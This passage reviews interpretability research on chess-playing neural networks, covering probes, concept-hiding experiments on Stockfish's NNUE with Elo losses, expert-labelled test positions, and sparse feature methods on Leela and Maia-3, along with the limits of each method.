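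Researchers can get a lower bound for probe scores by probing a network with random weights. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained small AlphaZero-style networks on boards of 4 by 5 and 6 by 6 squares. Before any training, probes on the larger network could detect a material advantage and a possible checkmate. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input past some of the layers. A high score on these concepts therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

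Hammersborg and Strümke's smaller network shows the opposite problem. It learned to play almost perfectly, but probes could only weakly detect whether it was in check. The researchers suggest that knowing about check matters less for finding legal moves on such a small board.

These labels come from simple rules and contain no engine weights, but the paper's definitions of them still vary. A table defines material advantage as having more pieces than the opponent, while the text defines it by comparing the pieces' value. The mate label means "checkmate is available" in the table, but in a plot's caption it means the opponent can give mate.

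### Hiding a concept from Stockfish's network

All these remedies test whether a network contains information about a concept, but not whether it uses that information. To test for use, Pálsson and Björnsson trained versions of Stockfish 15.1's NNUE on data that excluded a given concept. For the bishop pair, for example, they removed every training position in which only one side had both bishops. They did this for six concepts, removing less than 14% of the data each time. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal network.

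| Hidden concept | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers invented the concept of five dark-square pawns to be useless. Hiding it made no clear difference, given margins of error between 3 and 4 Elo.

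They also probed the networks for each concept, using a million positions from Lichess. They compared a linear probe (ridge regression), a set of decision trees, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units. The table shows how closely three measures based on the probes' accuracy correlate with the Elo losses.

| Measure | Linear | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
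| Accuracy on the normal network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Fall in accuracy when the concept is hidden | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gain in accuracy over an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that probe accuracy correlates only moderately with importance, and that accuracy alone is an unreliable measure of importance. Their clearest example is the bishop pair and the knight pair. Probes detect the two about equally well, but hiding the bishop pair lowers Elo about twice as much as hiding the knight pair.

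They also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss using data from the other five. Predictions based on the linear probe's accuracy were off by 9.6 Elo on average, only slightly better than the 10.2 from guessing the average loss of the other five concepts. Predictions based on the fall in the neural network probe's accuracy were off by 3.7 on average.

All these correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six concepts. The 95% confidence interval for the linear probe's correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the study doesn't establish how strong the relationship is. The comparison between bishops and knights is more reliable because it uses thousands of games for each concept.

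The six concepts are plain facts about the pieces on the board and include none of Stockfish's bonuses, so faulty engine labels can't explain the weak relationship. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on networks that were not exposed to the concept in training. A probe can evidently combine piece information that the network encodes anyway to detect a fact like the knight pair.

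The Elo losses are imperfect measures of importance too. The network trained without one-sided knight pairs overvalued the second knight, so part of its loss comes from that error. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that hiding one concept may also remove others correlated with it. The method also requires retraining the whole network, and it is hard to apply to a graded score such as king safety, which has no clear set of positions to drop.

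In another experiment, a network learned to compress a position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it almost perfectly. Late in training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, although the reconstruction still contained that information. A neural network probe didn't have this problem. A low linear score can therefore mean the network has packed the information more tightly.

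A chess network can also encode the correct move without choosing it. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network ranks first.

### Labels from test positions

Researchers can avoid Stockfish's formulas by using positions that experts have sorted by theme. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) took six themes, including knight outposts, open files and control of the centre, from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions. They probed four layers of an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search.

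Their best probes reached accuracies of up to 85% in early layers, but by layer 15 most had fallen to between 50% and 65%. The researchers conclude that the network's deeper layers drift away from human concepts. Some of Stockfish's scores showed a similar fall in AlphaZero, so the pattern isn't limited to engine labels. It also doesn't hold for every concept, since checkmate threats in AlphaZero didn't show it.

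Lomasov and colleagues also had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions, which the researchers attribute to memorised patterns in the network. The abstract reports a drop of 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. With 240 test positions, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of these drops could be due to chance. Different annotators labelled the new positions, and they may have applied the themes differently.

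Using positions that experts chose to illustrate a theme avoids the engine's errors but introduces selection errors. An expert chooses a position because it shows one theme clearly, but a position chosen for its open file can also have a knight outpost, and a probe that detects the outpost would be marked wrong. The chosen positions may also share something else, such as the stage of the game, which the probe could use as a new shortcut.

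The small number of positions is also a problem for training probes. The researchers' most flexible probe takes 79 vectors of 1,024 numbers as input, about 81,000 numbers in all, but was trained on at most a few thousand positions. It did worse than the simpler linear methods, which suggests that it had too little data. Its low accuracy in late layers is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are gone. More positions would help, but human labels are expensive.

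### Features found without labels

Newer methods search for patterns in the activations first and name them afterwards. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse replacements for the layers of a Leela network. Each replacement imitates its layer's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked at the squares where a feature was most active, named the feature, and wrote a rule to test the name. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of cases satisfying the rule where the feature is active.

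| Name given to the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Own pawn can capture a piece | 97% | 87% |
| Queens can be exchanged | 75% | 50% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67% | 10% |

Three chess players rated how consistently the features responded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from two kinds of replacement layer averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

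The researchers could also test whether the network used a feature. In one position, White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, because Black's rook doesn't defend that square. One feature marks the squares the rook defends. When the researchers copied that feature's activation onto h7, the probability of the winning move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. This supports their name for the feature more directly than a high r² could.

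The main source of error in this method is the name given to a feature. The mate-threat feature is active in only 10% of the cases its rule describes. Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often means their rule is too broad, because the network divides the concept among several more specific features. A third of the mate-threat feature's activations also fall outside the rule, so the name may be partly wrong. The rules are handwritten too, so they can contain mistakes like any other programmed label.

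In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Maia-3, a network that predicts human players' moves. They found 8,192 features, many of which seemed to correspond to tactics such as forks and pins. To avoid showing only the best examples, they annotated the first 20 features in each layer, since the order is arbitrary. But they named these features from the positions that activated them most strongly, which can miss what a feature does at its more common, weaker activations. They reported no precision or recall and call the results preliminary. Maia-3 also learned from human games, so human concepts are less surprising there than in AlphaZero.

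Neither list of features can show that a concept is missing. Lin and colleagues couldn't interpret some of the features they found, and their replacement layers reproduce the network only approximately. Even if no feature resembles king safety, the network may still represent it through many narrower features, or through one that nobody has named.
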